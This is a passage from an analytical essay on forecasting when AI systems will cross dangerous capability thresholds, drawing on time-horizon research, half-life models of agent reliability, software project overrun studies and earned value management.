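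Progress would be far slower if the tail were heavy even in log time. If a system still failed 1 task in *n* after *n* doublings, it would reach 90% after 10 doublings, or three years, and 99% after 100 doublings, or 30 years. Human working time cannot produce such a tail, because a task 100 doublings longer than an hour would take far longer than the age of the universe. The tail could arise only if tasks became harder for AI much faster than they became longer for people.

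Researchers have found little sign, over the range they have measured, that the hardest tasks hold most of the work. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI and compared the results with human times. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. They used the same relationship to estimate task lengths on other benchmarks, but left out hacking challenges that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates for those would be unreliable. The method therefore can't reliably measure the tasks that a pessimist worries about.

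Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of its human completion time curve. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbed almost steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern, and the curve could flatten or steepen again. Using a straight line on the logarithmic scale to forecast a 1,000-hour threshold therefore also relies on an assumption.

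Some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. Epoch AI noted that in 2025, when the best systems had a time horizon of about an hour on software tasks, they solved only a little over 40% of the original OSWorld benchmark's tasks. People needed a median of 112 seconds for the OSWorld tasks.

A missing skill caps the score. If 5% of the example's tasks require something the system cannot do, such as reading a cluttered screen, it scores 94% when it would otherwise have scored 99%, and no number of doublings lifts it above 95%. If a new training method then supplies the skill, the score gains the missing points all at once. The extrapolated date for full marks could therefore be too early or too late, but the date for a danger that doesn't involve the skill is unaffected.

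The tasks that remain unsolved may also be broken. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that none of the five leading entries had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid, for instance because the tests required something the description never mentioned. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The last few percent of such a benchmark contain little of the relevant difficulty. A system stuck at 92% may already have solved nearly all the valid tasks, and a forecaster who waits for it to solve the rest underestimates its progress.

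### The half-life model

So far the example has counted a task as either within a system's reach or beyond it. Dangerous work also requires some degree of reliability, and a 50% horizon leaves open how far a system is from 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of failing irrecoverably during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

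P(success) = 2^(−task length / half-life)

The half-life is the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. The formula describes an agent that cannot recover from mistakes attempting a task with many steps, all of which must succeed.

It follows that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Because horizons grow exponentially, the wait for each extra nine is still moderate. Ord calculated that it is about two years if horizons double every seven months, as METR had then measured. At the example's doubling time of 3.6 months, it is about one year.

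Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the same kind of decay on 3,840 AI attempts at 50 computational mathematics problems. When they grouped the problems by human solving time, the exponential curve explained a median of 92% of the variation across 22 system set-ups, which they call moderate support for the decay model. They also cite an earlier experiment in which problems that combined several mathematical skills had success rates close to the product of the rates for each skill, as the decay model would predict.

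In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a shape parameter *k*:

P(success) = 2^(−(task length / 50% horizon)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI systems, compared with 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6 instead of 1, an agent's chance of completing a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon is 9% rather than 0.4%. But its 99% horizon shrinks from a seventieth of its 50% horizon to less than a thousandth.

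METR's curve fits the data about as well as Ord's new formula, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain". A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about 16 months in the example.

A falling average failure rate also need not mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate. The long tasks that agents complete are then mostly easy ones, so the average rate appears to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the curve of success against task length is shallow enough, a falling, constant or rising risk within each task can produce exactly the same curve. METR's repeated runs of the same tasks contain more information, and Zhao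 found no evidence in them that the risk falls.

The results from *OSWorld 2.0* look like such a mixture. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes. If success fell with a constant half-life, a 24% rate on half-hour tasks would imply only about 4% on 67-minute tasks. The agent apparently could do some tasks and not others, and length mattered little up to about two and a quarter hours. It completed almost none of the longer tasks.

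Zhao also ran an experiment that counts against treating a long task as a string of short ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to carry a number through a chain of multiplications and additions. One version of the chain was twice as long as the other, but the first 24 steps were the same in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the difference. If real operations behave similarly, testing each stage of an attack separately will make models look closer to completing the whole attack than they are.

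### One success or every step

These high-reliability horizons matter for attacks in which every step must succeed, and much less for attacks that can simply be repeated until one works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 2%, 35 tries give slightly better than even odds and 114 give 90%.

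The same piece of work can therefore correspond to two very different thresholds. Consider an attack that would take a skilled person eight hours. One attacker can make 100 tries and wants a 50% chance of at least one success, so each try needs a success rate of only 0.7%. Another has one try and wants a 99% chance of success. The table shows the 50% horizon an AI system needs in each case.

| | Constant risk of failure (*k* = 1) | Falling risk of failure (*k* = 0.6) |
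|---|---|---|
| One success in 100 tries | 1.1 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% reliability on one try | 550 hours | 9,300 hours |
| Wait between the two, doubling every 3.6 months | 32 months | 54 months |

Under the half-life model, a system would score about 49% on the example benchmark when it crosses the lower threshold and about 99% when it crosses the upper one. A forecast that expects danger only at a full score would therefore be far too late for an attacker who can try many times, but roughly right for one who needs near-certain success. Under Ord's revision, the thresholds are further apart, so a lucky success would become possible sooner than the half-life model implied and highly reliable operations would become possible later.

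The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. METR ran each system several times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If each run had succeeded independently at the average rate for tasks of that length, the figure would have been about 60%. A system that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so 100 tries at one target give a far lower chance of success than 100 independent tries would.

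The same consistency also helps when an operation must work every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs that found the horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under the half-life model, it would be four times shorter if the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard.

Repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns across a whole set of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the benefit of repeated attempts follows a power law only if success rates on individual problems have a power-law tail near zero, meaning that there are many problems the system almost never solves. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that, in that case, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−α), where α depends on how many near-impossible problems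 there are. If α is 0.5, halving the failures takes four times as many tries.

This heavy tail persists even with extra attempts, and it protects some targets much better than others. A criminal who will take any victim can skip the hard cases, but someone who must break into one particular hardened system has to solve one. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes a complete attack on a hardened target, so an average score over many easier targets could make that level look closer than it is. For ordinary cybercrime, the share of targets breached at least once in a hundred attempts is the better early warning, because it can be high while the score on single attempts is still low.

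## Software projects that stayed 90 percent complete

Software managers struggled with the last few percent of a project long before AI forecasters did. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs joked that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Jon Bentley popularized this ninety-ninety rule in a 1985 magazine column on programming. The two shares add up to 180% of the planned time, so by this rule a team that has written 90% of the code is only halfway through the time it will need.

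The rule is an aphorism, not based on measurements. Researchers have since recorded how late real projects run and worked out why. Their explanations are a better guide than the rule to whether AI progress should follow the same pattern.

### Why projects stall near the end

Researchers call this pattern the 90% syndrome. *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) describes a project that reaches about 90% on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. Its two detailed cases, code-named Python and Rattlesnake, are chip-design projects rather than ordinary software. The table applies the straight-line formula to each project at its deadline, when neither had quite reached 90%.

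| | Python | Rattlesnake |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 39 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Reported progress at the deadline | 73% | 79% |
| Weeks left, on a straight line | 14 | 9 |
| Weeks actually left | 30 | 47 |

The straight-line forecast was wrong by a factor of two for Python and five for Rattlesnake, although Rattlesnake had the higher percentage. Rattlesnake's managers had planned a single pass from product definition to production. But tests of the first prototype revealed major problems, so the team had to revise the design, and tests of the second prototype revealed more problems.

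Ford and Sterman built a computer simulation of how this happens. In the simulation, when someone finishes a task, a colleague checks it. If the check finds a fault, the team corrects the task and checks it again. If the check misses the fault, the team counts the task as finished and passes it to the next stage, where other people build on it. They may find the fault only when someone tests a prototype, which can't happen until most of the design is complete. The task then goes back to the people who did it, who have to agree with the testers on what is wrong. After they correct it, the later stages have to redo their work and test the product again.

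Until the tests, the reported percentage therefore includes work that the team will have to redo. *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) gives the example of a project reported as 90% complete when only 70% of the real work is done, which leaves three times as much work as the report implies.

In Ford and Sterman's basic simulation, rework made the total effort 55% larger than the project's nominal size, even with ample staff and equipment. The finished product still had uncorrected errors in 5% of the work. When Ford and Sterman increased the overlap between stages by half, the project took 22% less time, but the share of uncorrected errors rose to 6.7%. A project can therefore reach 100% with faults that only the customer will discover. The simulation closely reproduces Python's delays, but Ford and Sterman set it up using interviews with Python's staff. The match is good evidence that hidden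 rework can cause such a delay, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

People also make the reports too optimistic. Engineers at one manufacturer told Ford and Sterman that they had skipped the analysis of possible failures for a first prototype because they had no time. Python's managers expected some rework but planned for almost none, because the company believed that ambitious targets kept people motivated. Some developers also conceal known problems from colleagues and managers, a practice Ford and Sterman (2003) examine in a companion paper, *The Liar's Club*.

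The main evidence on software comes from simulations of NASA projects. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, traces the syndrome to a combination of two causes. Managers underestimate the job, and they can't see how much of it is done because half-written software gives few visible signs of progress. Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, explains that programmers who can't tell whether a program is 40% or 50% complete often divide the time they have spent by the time in the budget. Their reported progress then matches the plan regardless of how much they have finished, and nobody notices the error until the budget has nearly run out.

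NASA's DE-A project, which produced control software for a satellite, shows how far off such a report can be. The team planned to write 16,000 program instructions in 1,100 person-days but delivered 24,400 instructions after 2,200 person-days. If it had measured progress against the original budget, it would have reported 90% completion after 990 person-days, which was 45% of the effort the project ultimately took. Counting instructions would have been only slightly more accurate, because the team would have reported 90% after writing 59% of the final program.

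DE-A took twice the planned effort but only 19% more time, 380 working days instead of 320. NASA needed the software before it could launch the satellite, so managers hired many more people near the end. An AI developer, or any other organisation that is willing to spend enough, can likewise prevent much of an effort overrun from becoming a delay.

### How large overruns are

Case studies tend to feature projects that went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to the average project. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from six Western countries and concluded that 60% to 80% of projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort and cost is probably 30% to 40%. One of the surveys, which covered 72 American projects, found a median cost overrun of 34% and a schedule overrun of 22%.

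None of the ten surveys used a random sample, and many relied on managers to report their own overruns. Where the response rate is known, between 23% and 51% of the people contacted replied. Still, Jørgensen again put the average overrun at about 30% in a later article, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (republished by InfoQ), and reported little change since the 1980s.

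A 30% overrun can make progress reports badly understate the work left, because the whole overrun falls in the part of the project still to come. Suppose a project with a budget of 100 days will really take 130, and the team reports progress by dividing days spent by days budgeted. When it reports 90%, it has 40 days of work left instead of 10, so a 30% overrun on the whole project has become a fourfold error about the remainder. The average project can therefore feel like Cargill's joke, the ninety-ninety rule, to a manager near the end, even though its total overrun is far below 80%.

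In the largest set of records, however, the typical project cost about as much as estimated. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies willing to share their records, and the rest from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. For the 4,677 projects with usable cost data, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and overruns and underruns were about equally common. The mean ratio was 1.8 because a few projects went far over budget. In the most extreme case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

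Among projects that cost at least twice their budget, the overruns fit a power law with *a* at about 1.3, the same kind of curve as the Pareto distribution of task lengths. On that curve, 41% of these projects cost more than four times their budget, and 5% cost more than 20 times their budget. The most extreme overruns were even more common than the curve implies. A lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fitted the data significantly worse.

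Delays matter more than cost overruns for forecasting how near a threshold is. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data on 962 projects, which also fit a power law, but with *a* at about 2.3. In the tail, only about 20% of the projects that exceed a given schedule ratio also exceed twice that ratio, compared with 41% for costs. Using the cost figures to forecast dates would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk of an extreme delay.

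The sample probably makes projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep and share good records may also run their projects better. The data also leave out cancelled projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of them unconnected and one connected to 75 others. In each of 5,000 runs, one component went over budget and caused an equal overrun in every component that depended on it, and so on down the chain. The totals were consistent with a power law. This result is less impressive because the researchers had built in a few highly connected components and allowed the first overrun to be as large as 280 times a component's normal cost. The simulation supports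 their explanation as a possibility, but it can't establish how often real projects fail this way.

### The disputed CHAOS figures

The CHAOS report by the consultancy Standish Group (1995), based on a 1994 survey, gave much gloomier figures. According to the report, companies would cancel 31.1% of software projects before completion, and another 52.7% would cost 189% of their original estimates. Only about 16% counted as successes. Researchers, government advisers and consultants have quoted these figures for decades as proof of a software crisis.

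*How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken, 2006) found that people disagreed about what Standish's main figure meant. Standish described its result both as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an 89% overrun, and as a 189% overrun. In a sample of 50 web documents that cited the figure, half used the higher reading and half the lower. Standish also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. By its own account, it asked executives "to share failure stories", which is a poor way to find typical projects.

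When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it had selected the projects, the company replied that providing such information would be like giving away its business. The two researchers concede that they have not proved the figure wrong. But comparable surveys from the same period found overruns of about a third. Standish's own average also fell from 189% in 1994 to 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002, a rapid improvement that is hard to believe when other surveys found almost none.

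Standish attributed the changes to the industry. InfoQ, a news site for software developers, reported that the shift between 1994 and 1996 worried founder Jim Johnson and his colleagues. They held back the 1996 survey while they investigated, and concluded that companies had started to plan and run projects differently.

Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) tested Standish's definitions on 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, and the results did not reflect how those projects had gone. They object that Standish defines success only by the accuracy of cost, time and feature estimates, and counts errors in only one direction. Under that rule, a manager who pads every budget would always succeed, while one whose estimates are too high as often as too low would fail half the time. Eveleens and Verhoef also object that Standish's averages are meaningless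 because they combine forecasts from organisations with different, unknown biases. Their case is much stronger than Standish's, and nobody should use the 189% figure to argue that AI forecasts are too early.

### Forecasting from similar projects

This research recommends reference class forecasting as the remedy. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people underestimate costs and completion times because they think about the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. A reference class forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, calculates the ratio of actual to planned time for each, and applies the spread of those ratios to the new plan.

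A manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that its products took 225% of the planned time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%. Based on those figures, the forecast for a new product with a 40-week plan would be 90 weeks, give or take 34. The manager joked that the company could predict a project's length "plus or minus a project". The range is wide, but the 40-week plan is still well below it.

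Jørgensen lists using relevant historical data among the well-supported ways to improve estimates. Experts asked for a minimum and a maximum almost always choose a range that is too narrow, so Jørgensen recommends basing the range on the size of past errors. This method is less helpful for very large projects, since few similar ones exist.

Because cost overruns have heavy tails, their median and mean can differ widely. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, the median project came in on budget, but the mean overrun was 80%. A forecast should therefore give the chances of several outcomes. Past results also depend partly on the estimates made at the time. Abdel-Hamid argues that a different estimate creates a different project, because a tight schedule changes how many people managers hire and how much pressure they apply.

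The natural reference class for an AI forecast is earlier AI benchmarks. Forecasters can compare how long systems took to climb from 90% to 99% with the time predicted by a straight-line projection. They can do much less of this for danger thresholds, because companies have only had them for a few years.

### Where AI progress resembles a project

Benchmark scores most closely resemble software progress reports in how they count progress. Python's records relied partly on the number of lines of code written, which, like a benchmark score, does not reflect how much effort the rest will take. Benchmark scores have a clear advantage over many progress reports because someone grades the answers. An AI developer can't calculate a score by dividing money spent by money budgeted, so poor visibility, one of Abdel-Hamid's two causes, is much weaker for benchmarks.

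Hidden faults affect benchmarks too, because graders miss them just as a software project's own checks do. Suppose a system passes 90% of a benchmark's programming tasks, but a fifth of the passing programs contain serious faults that the automatic tests miss, so only 72% of its answers are sound. In a software project, someone would eventually discover the faults, and reported progress would slow or fall. The benchmark score stays at 90% because nobody has to use the programs. The faults can therefore delay the dangerous capability threshold without delaying a full score.

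Integration creates a similar gap. Rattlesnake's serious problems appeared when engineers tested a whole prototype, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment suggests that AI systems can also do worse on a long chain of steps than on its parts. The resemblance to software projects is strong when the benchmark consists of short, separate tasks and the threshold requires a long operation to succeed from start to finish. It mostly disappears if the benchmark already consists of complete attacks on realistic systems.

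### Where the comparison breaks down

A project team stays roughly as capable as it was at the start. Adding people can even slow it down for a while, because newcomers are less productive and experienced colleagues have to train them. AI developers, by contrast, replace the model doing the work with a better one every few months. Suppose a forecaster expects the remaining work to take 10 months, but it would take 40 at the present speed. A team that never gets faster needs all 40 months. If the model's working speed doubles every year, the same work takes about 21 months, so the forecast is off by a factor of about two instead of four. Faster improvement would shrink the error further. The size of past software overruns is therefore a poor guide to delays in AI, even if forecasters underestimate the remaining work as badly as project managers do.

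A benchmark also differs from a project plan. The customer needs every task on the plan, and the team has to add any that the managers forgot, which is how DE-A grew by half. NASA could not have launched its satellite with 60% of the control software, but an AI system may become dangerous well before it passes every task on a hacking test. In that case, adding time for overruns would make a straight-line forecast worse.

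The comparison with DE-A becomes useful again if serious harm requires abilities that the benchmark omits. If those abilities would take as much work as another 30 points on a 100-point benchmark, a system that scores 90 has 40 points' worth of work left instead of 10, as in the 130-day project. A forecaster can look for such omissions by comparing the benchmark's tasks with the definition of the threshold.

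AI developers can also train their systems on the kinds of task those systems still fail. Finishing one remaining item in a software project rarely finishes the others, but training a new model on thousands of similar problems may remove a whole group of failures at once. The model can then reach a full score much sooner than the record of software projects would suggest. This does not necessarily bring the dangerous capability threshold closer by the same amount, because the model may have learned the style of the test more than the underlying skill. Ho and colleagues found little sign of such inflation, but they checked general benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities.

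Jørgensen's work suggests another reason not to apply the 30% average overrun to AI benchmarks. Overruns are particularly common when companies bid for contracts, because clients tend to pick the lowest offer, which often comes from the bidder who has most underestimated the job. For software that companies develop in-house, Jørgensen finds no general tendency to underestimate, and perhaps a tendency to overestimate. Part of the average overrun therefore comes from how clients choose among bids, and benchmark scores aren't selected that way.

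A forecaster who doubles every predicted wait because software projects run late has no good basis for choosing a factor of two. A later date needs specific evidence that passing answers contain hidden faults, that the benchmark tests only separate parts of an operation, or that the threshold requires abilities missing from the task list. If none of these applies, the history of software projects is no reason to expect the danger later than the AI evidence suggests.

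## What earned value management shows about counting finished work

Large engineering projects use earned value management to guard against managers who report whatever percentage of progress they like. The method gives each piece of work a budget in advance and credits that budget to the project once the team has done the work. *Class Deviation*, a set of US Department of Defense (DoD) rules in force since February 2026, requires the method on contracts of $50 million or more that reimburse costs or pay incentives. DoD discourages it on fixed-price contracts and exempts contracts that are mainly for software.

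A benchmark score counts finished work, as earned value management does, but more simply. Earned value records show when that count is a good guide to how much time remains and when it isn't.

### Three amounts and two ratios

The method tracks three amounts. Planned value is the budget for the work the team should have finished by now. Earned value is the budget for the work it has finished. Actual cost is what it has spent. The main industry standard, EIA's *Earned Value Management Systems* (1998), explains that managers need earned value because comparing only planned and actual spending doesn't show how much of the planned work the money has bought.

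Managers then calculate two indices and a forecast:

cost performance index (CPI) = earned value / actual cost

schedule performance index (SPI) = earned value / planned value

estimate at completion = total budget / CPI

With a CPI of 0.8, every dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of budgeted work. At that rate, a project budgeted at 1,000 hours would need 1,250. This forecast assumes that the remaining work will overrun its budget by the same proportion as the finished work.

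### On schedule until month nine

An invented project has 100 work packages, each budgeted at 10 hours. The team works 100 hours a month, so it plans to finish ten packages a month and the whole project in month 10. After nine months it has finished 90 packages. Planned value, earned value and actual cost are all 900 hours, both indices are 1.0, and the forecast is still month 10. But the last ten packages take 60 hours each, so the project ends in month 15.

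| End of month | Packages finished | SPI | CPI | Forecast finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 11.8 |
| 12 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 12.6 |
| 13 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 13.5 |
| 14 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 15.0 |

Until the project ends, every forecast in the table puts the finish no more than a month away, because the CPI averages a few slow packages with 90 quick ones. The SPI is worse, because it improves every month from month 10 onwards while the project falls further behind, and it ends at 1.0 with the project five months late. *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* explains that this happens to any late project, since planned value stops growing at the planned finish date and earned value eventually catches up with it.

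A forecast based only on recent work is more accurate. In months 10 to 12, the team spent 300 hours and earned 50. At that rate, the remaining 50 budgeted hours will take another 300 hours of work, which correctly puts completion in month 15.

No index could have shown a problem in month nine, because all the finished work had gone to plan. The forecast was wrong because the team did the easy packages first. If they had done one hard package with every nine easy ones, each group of ten would have taken 150 hours. The CPI would have been 0.67 after the first group, halfway through month two, and the forecast would have been month 15. The estimate at completion is reliable when the finished packages are representative of the unfinished ones.

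### Rules for crediting work

Managers also have to decide how much credit to give a half-finished package, and they can inflate progress under all the usual rules for doing this. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* lists these rules. It was published in 2020 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress.

| Rule | Credit | A way to inflate it |
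|---|---|---|
| 0/100 | Nothing until the package is complete, then its whole budget | Do the easy packages first, or declare a package complete before anyone has tested it |
| 50/50 | Half the budget at the start and half at the end | Start many packages at once |
| Weighted milestones | A fixed share of the budget at each interim milestone | Give the early milestones most of the weight |
| Manager's estimate | The percentage that the manager thinks is complete | Report the percentage in the plan |

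Under the 50/50 rule, the team in the example could start all ten remaining packages on the last day of month nine and report 95% instead of 90%. The 0/100 rule prevents this, but GAO recommends it only for packages that should start and end within one reporting period, typically a month. For longer packages, GAO prefers milestones, with at least one in every period.

Managers can manipulate the budgets as well as the credit. Suppose all 100 packages take 10 hours each, but the plan allots 12 hours to each of the first 50 and 8 to each of the last 50. Halfway through, the team has earned 600 hours for 500 hours of work, so its CPI is 1.2 and the forecast for the whole project is 833 hours instead of 1,000. GAO calls this front-loading and warns that it hides problems until it is too late to correct them. Front-loading need not be dishonest; in the defence department's experience, all contracts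 are front-loaded to some degree because planners know more about the work that comes first.

Some managers keep revising the budget to match what they have spent, which GAO calls a rubber baseline. GAO also advises against paying contractors bonuses for good index values, because this rewards them for overstating progress. AI developers who advertise their benchmark scores have a similar incentive.

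### Measuring delay in time

In 2003 Walt Lipke proposed a fix for the SPI called earned schedule. It takes the time the plan allowed for earning the team's current total and divides it by the time that has actually passed. At the end of month 12, the team in the example has earned 950 hours, which the plan expected after 9.5 months, so the new index is 9.5/12, or 0.79. At the end of the project, the new index is 10/15, or 0.67, while the ordinary SPI is 1.0.

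Earned schedule also improves forecasts. *Refining earned schedule* reports that a method based on it predicted project duration better than its rivals in a 2007 comparison by Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde. This is unsurprising, according to the paper, because the method keeps re-estimating the delay from project data, whereas one rival relies on overall quantities it assumes are constant. Earned schedule measures a delay correctly once it has begun, but it can't show that the remaining packages are harder. In month nine of the example, the new index is 9/9, or 1.0, so the project appears to be on schedule.

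### How stable is the cost index?

Defenders of earned value have long said that the CPI hardly changes once a project is 20% complete, which would let managers forecast the final cost very early. Christensen and Heise tested this claim in *Cost Performance Index Stability* (1993), using 155 US defence contracts from 1971 to 1991. They counted the index as stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values between then and the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. It was stable from 20% completion in 134 contracts and from 50% completion in 153, and when it did change, it usually fell.

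In the invented project, the CPI drops by 0.33 after 90% completion. Only two of the 155 real contracts had a CPI that varied by as much as 0.2 over their entire second half, which is good evidence against expecting every project's CPI to collapse at the end.

The CPI's stability is weaker evidence about how long the remaining work will take. Christensen and Heise explain that the index is stable "largely because it is a cumulative index", in which each new month matters less than the one before. When they calculated the CPI over three-month periods instead, it was stable in the second half of only 10 contracts. Their definition of stability also allows a project with a CPI of 1.0 at 90% completion to end just above 0.8, even though the last tenth of the work would have cost almost 3.5 times its budget. If the team worked at a constant rate, the last month of the plan would take nearly three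 and a half months.

Henderson and Zwikael concluded in 2008 that the finding can't be generalised across project types. Mosaic Projects' *CPI Stability Myth* says that small commercial projects rarely have a stable CPI. *Cost performance index stability* (2018), by Clayson, Thal and White, found that the index settled in environmental clean-up projects only after 41% of the project's duration.

Even a stable index doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. *Analyzing Stability of Estimates at Completion* found that cost forecasts based on earned value did not settle within 10% of the final cost until projects were about 70% complete. That percentage is based on the final budget, which may be much larger than the original one. A manager in the middle of a project doesn't know the final budget, so can't be sure the project has reached 70%.

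### Quality and the critical path

Paul Solomon, who helped draft the EIA standard, became one of its critics. Solomon (2005) points to the standard's statement that earned value measures the quantity of work, not its quality or technical content. A team can therefore earn its whole budget for an aircraft design that is still too heavy. Solomon (2006) says this leads to overstated progress, underestimated remaining work and inadequate early warning. GAO recommends tying credit to technical results, such as software units that have passed their tests, and budgeting separately for expected rework.

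The other common objection concerns the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that depend on one another. A delay to any task on it delays the whole project. The SPI adds up budgets without accounting for these dependencies. If one part of a project is three months ahead and another is three months behind, the SPI may be close to 1.0, but the project will be late if the late part is on the critical path. GAO notes that managers can move spare money from one part to another, but not spare time.

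*The earned schedule* (Anbari, 2012) describes how managers commonly use earned value to forecast the cost and critical path analysis to forecast the finish date. A benchmark average needs a similar supplement. A system may gain 20 points by getting better at finding software flaws, but it is no closer to carrying out a complete attack if it still can't move through a network undetected.

### The case for early warning

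Despite these faults, earned value has exposed failing projects while the people running them were still promising success. The best-known case is the US Navy's A-12 bomber. Christensen and Heise recount that at 48% completion, the contractors had produced 76 cents' worth of budgeted work for each dollar spent. To stay within budget, they would have had to produce $1.22 worth per dollar from then on. The government's cost forecasts were up to $1 billion higher than the contractors'. Senior civilian officials did not learn how serious the figures were, and the government terminated the contract in January 1991.

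GAO gives a similar account of the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon. The programme's overrun grew from $50 million to almost $300 million in fiscal year 2003, yet the contractor still predicted it would finish on budget. GAO used earned value data to forecast an overrun of $400 million to almost $1 billion. The team had done little testing of individual components, and parts failed when engineers put them together.

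Larger samples support these cases. The defence department observed, from more than 500 contracts, that a project already over budget at 15% completion is highly unlikely to recover, as Christensen reports in *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts*. GAO cites studies of more than 700 programmes that reached much the same conclusion.

This evidence concerns projects whose figures were already bad. It doesn't establish that good figures are equally trustworthy, and the CPI's tendency to fall suggests they aren't. GAO accordingly treats a forecast based on the cumulative CPI as a best case. A project manager should take a CPI of 0.76 at the halfway point very seriously, but should put much less trust in a CPI of 1.0.

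### A benchmark as a list of work packages

A benchmark score is earned value under the 0/100 rule, with the same budget for every task. But it comes without a planned value or actual cost. If a system gains 10 points, a forecaster can't tell from the score whether its developer spent the same as before or ten times as much, and so can't tell how long the developer could afford to keep up that pace.

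The solved tasks on a benchmark are also unrepresentative of the unsolved ones, because systems mostly fail the tasks that are hardest for them. A project team may happen to leave its hardest packages until last, but on a benchmark this is the normal order. A high benchmark score is therefore more like month nine of the invented project than like a typical defence contract.

The obvious fix is to weight each task by the hours it takes a skilled person, which METR and others already record for some tests. In the invented project, this gives the correct finish date. The 90 easy packages take 900 hours and the ten hard ones take 600, so the project is 60% complete after nine months instead of 90%. At that rate, it reaches 100% in month 15.

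For AI systems, weighting tasks by hours overcorrects. In the earlier example of a benchmark with lognormal task lengths, the system took 11 months to go from solving 90% of the tasks to solving 99%. A straight line through the task count predicted three months, while a straight line through the system's share of the hours would have predicted about two years. The hours-based forecast is too long because hours measure the work that remains but not how fast the system's abilities are growing.

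Weighting also requires knowing how many hours each task takes. People can time the tasks they have done, but the benchmark's builders often have to guess for the hardest ones, and those guesses make up most of the total hours. In the lognormal example, a system that has solved all but the longest 20 of the 200 tasks has a weighted score of 24%. If the builders guessed half the true length for those 20 tasks, the score would be 38%, and if they guessed double, it would be 13%.

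No weighting can account for work that is missing from the list. Projects have some protection against this because their plans include budgets for distant work that nobody has yet described in detail, and a typical contractor holds another 5% to 10% in reserve. Customers also add work as they discover that they need it. Christensen and Heise classed 46 of their 155 contracts as having unstable budgets for this reason, and noted that the percentage complete on such a contract could fall. A benchmark's list of tasks is fixed, so its score does not fall when someone realises that a real attack involves more work.

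NASA had committed to a first flight of its Space Launch System rocket by November 2018, but its contractors measured their earned value against an internal goal of December 2017. GAO found that the data gave little insight into progress towards the date NASA had promised. A benchmark score can likewise measure progress towards the wrong target, even if its builders weight the tasks carefully.

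## How AI benchmarks filled up, and what forecasters expected

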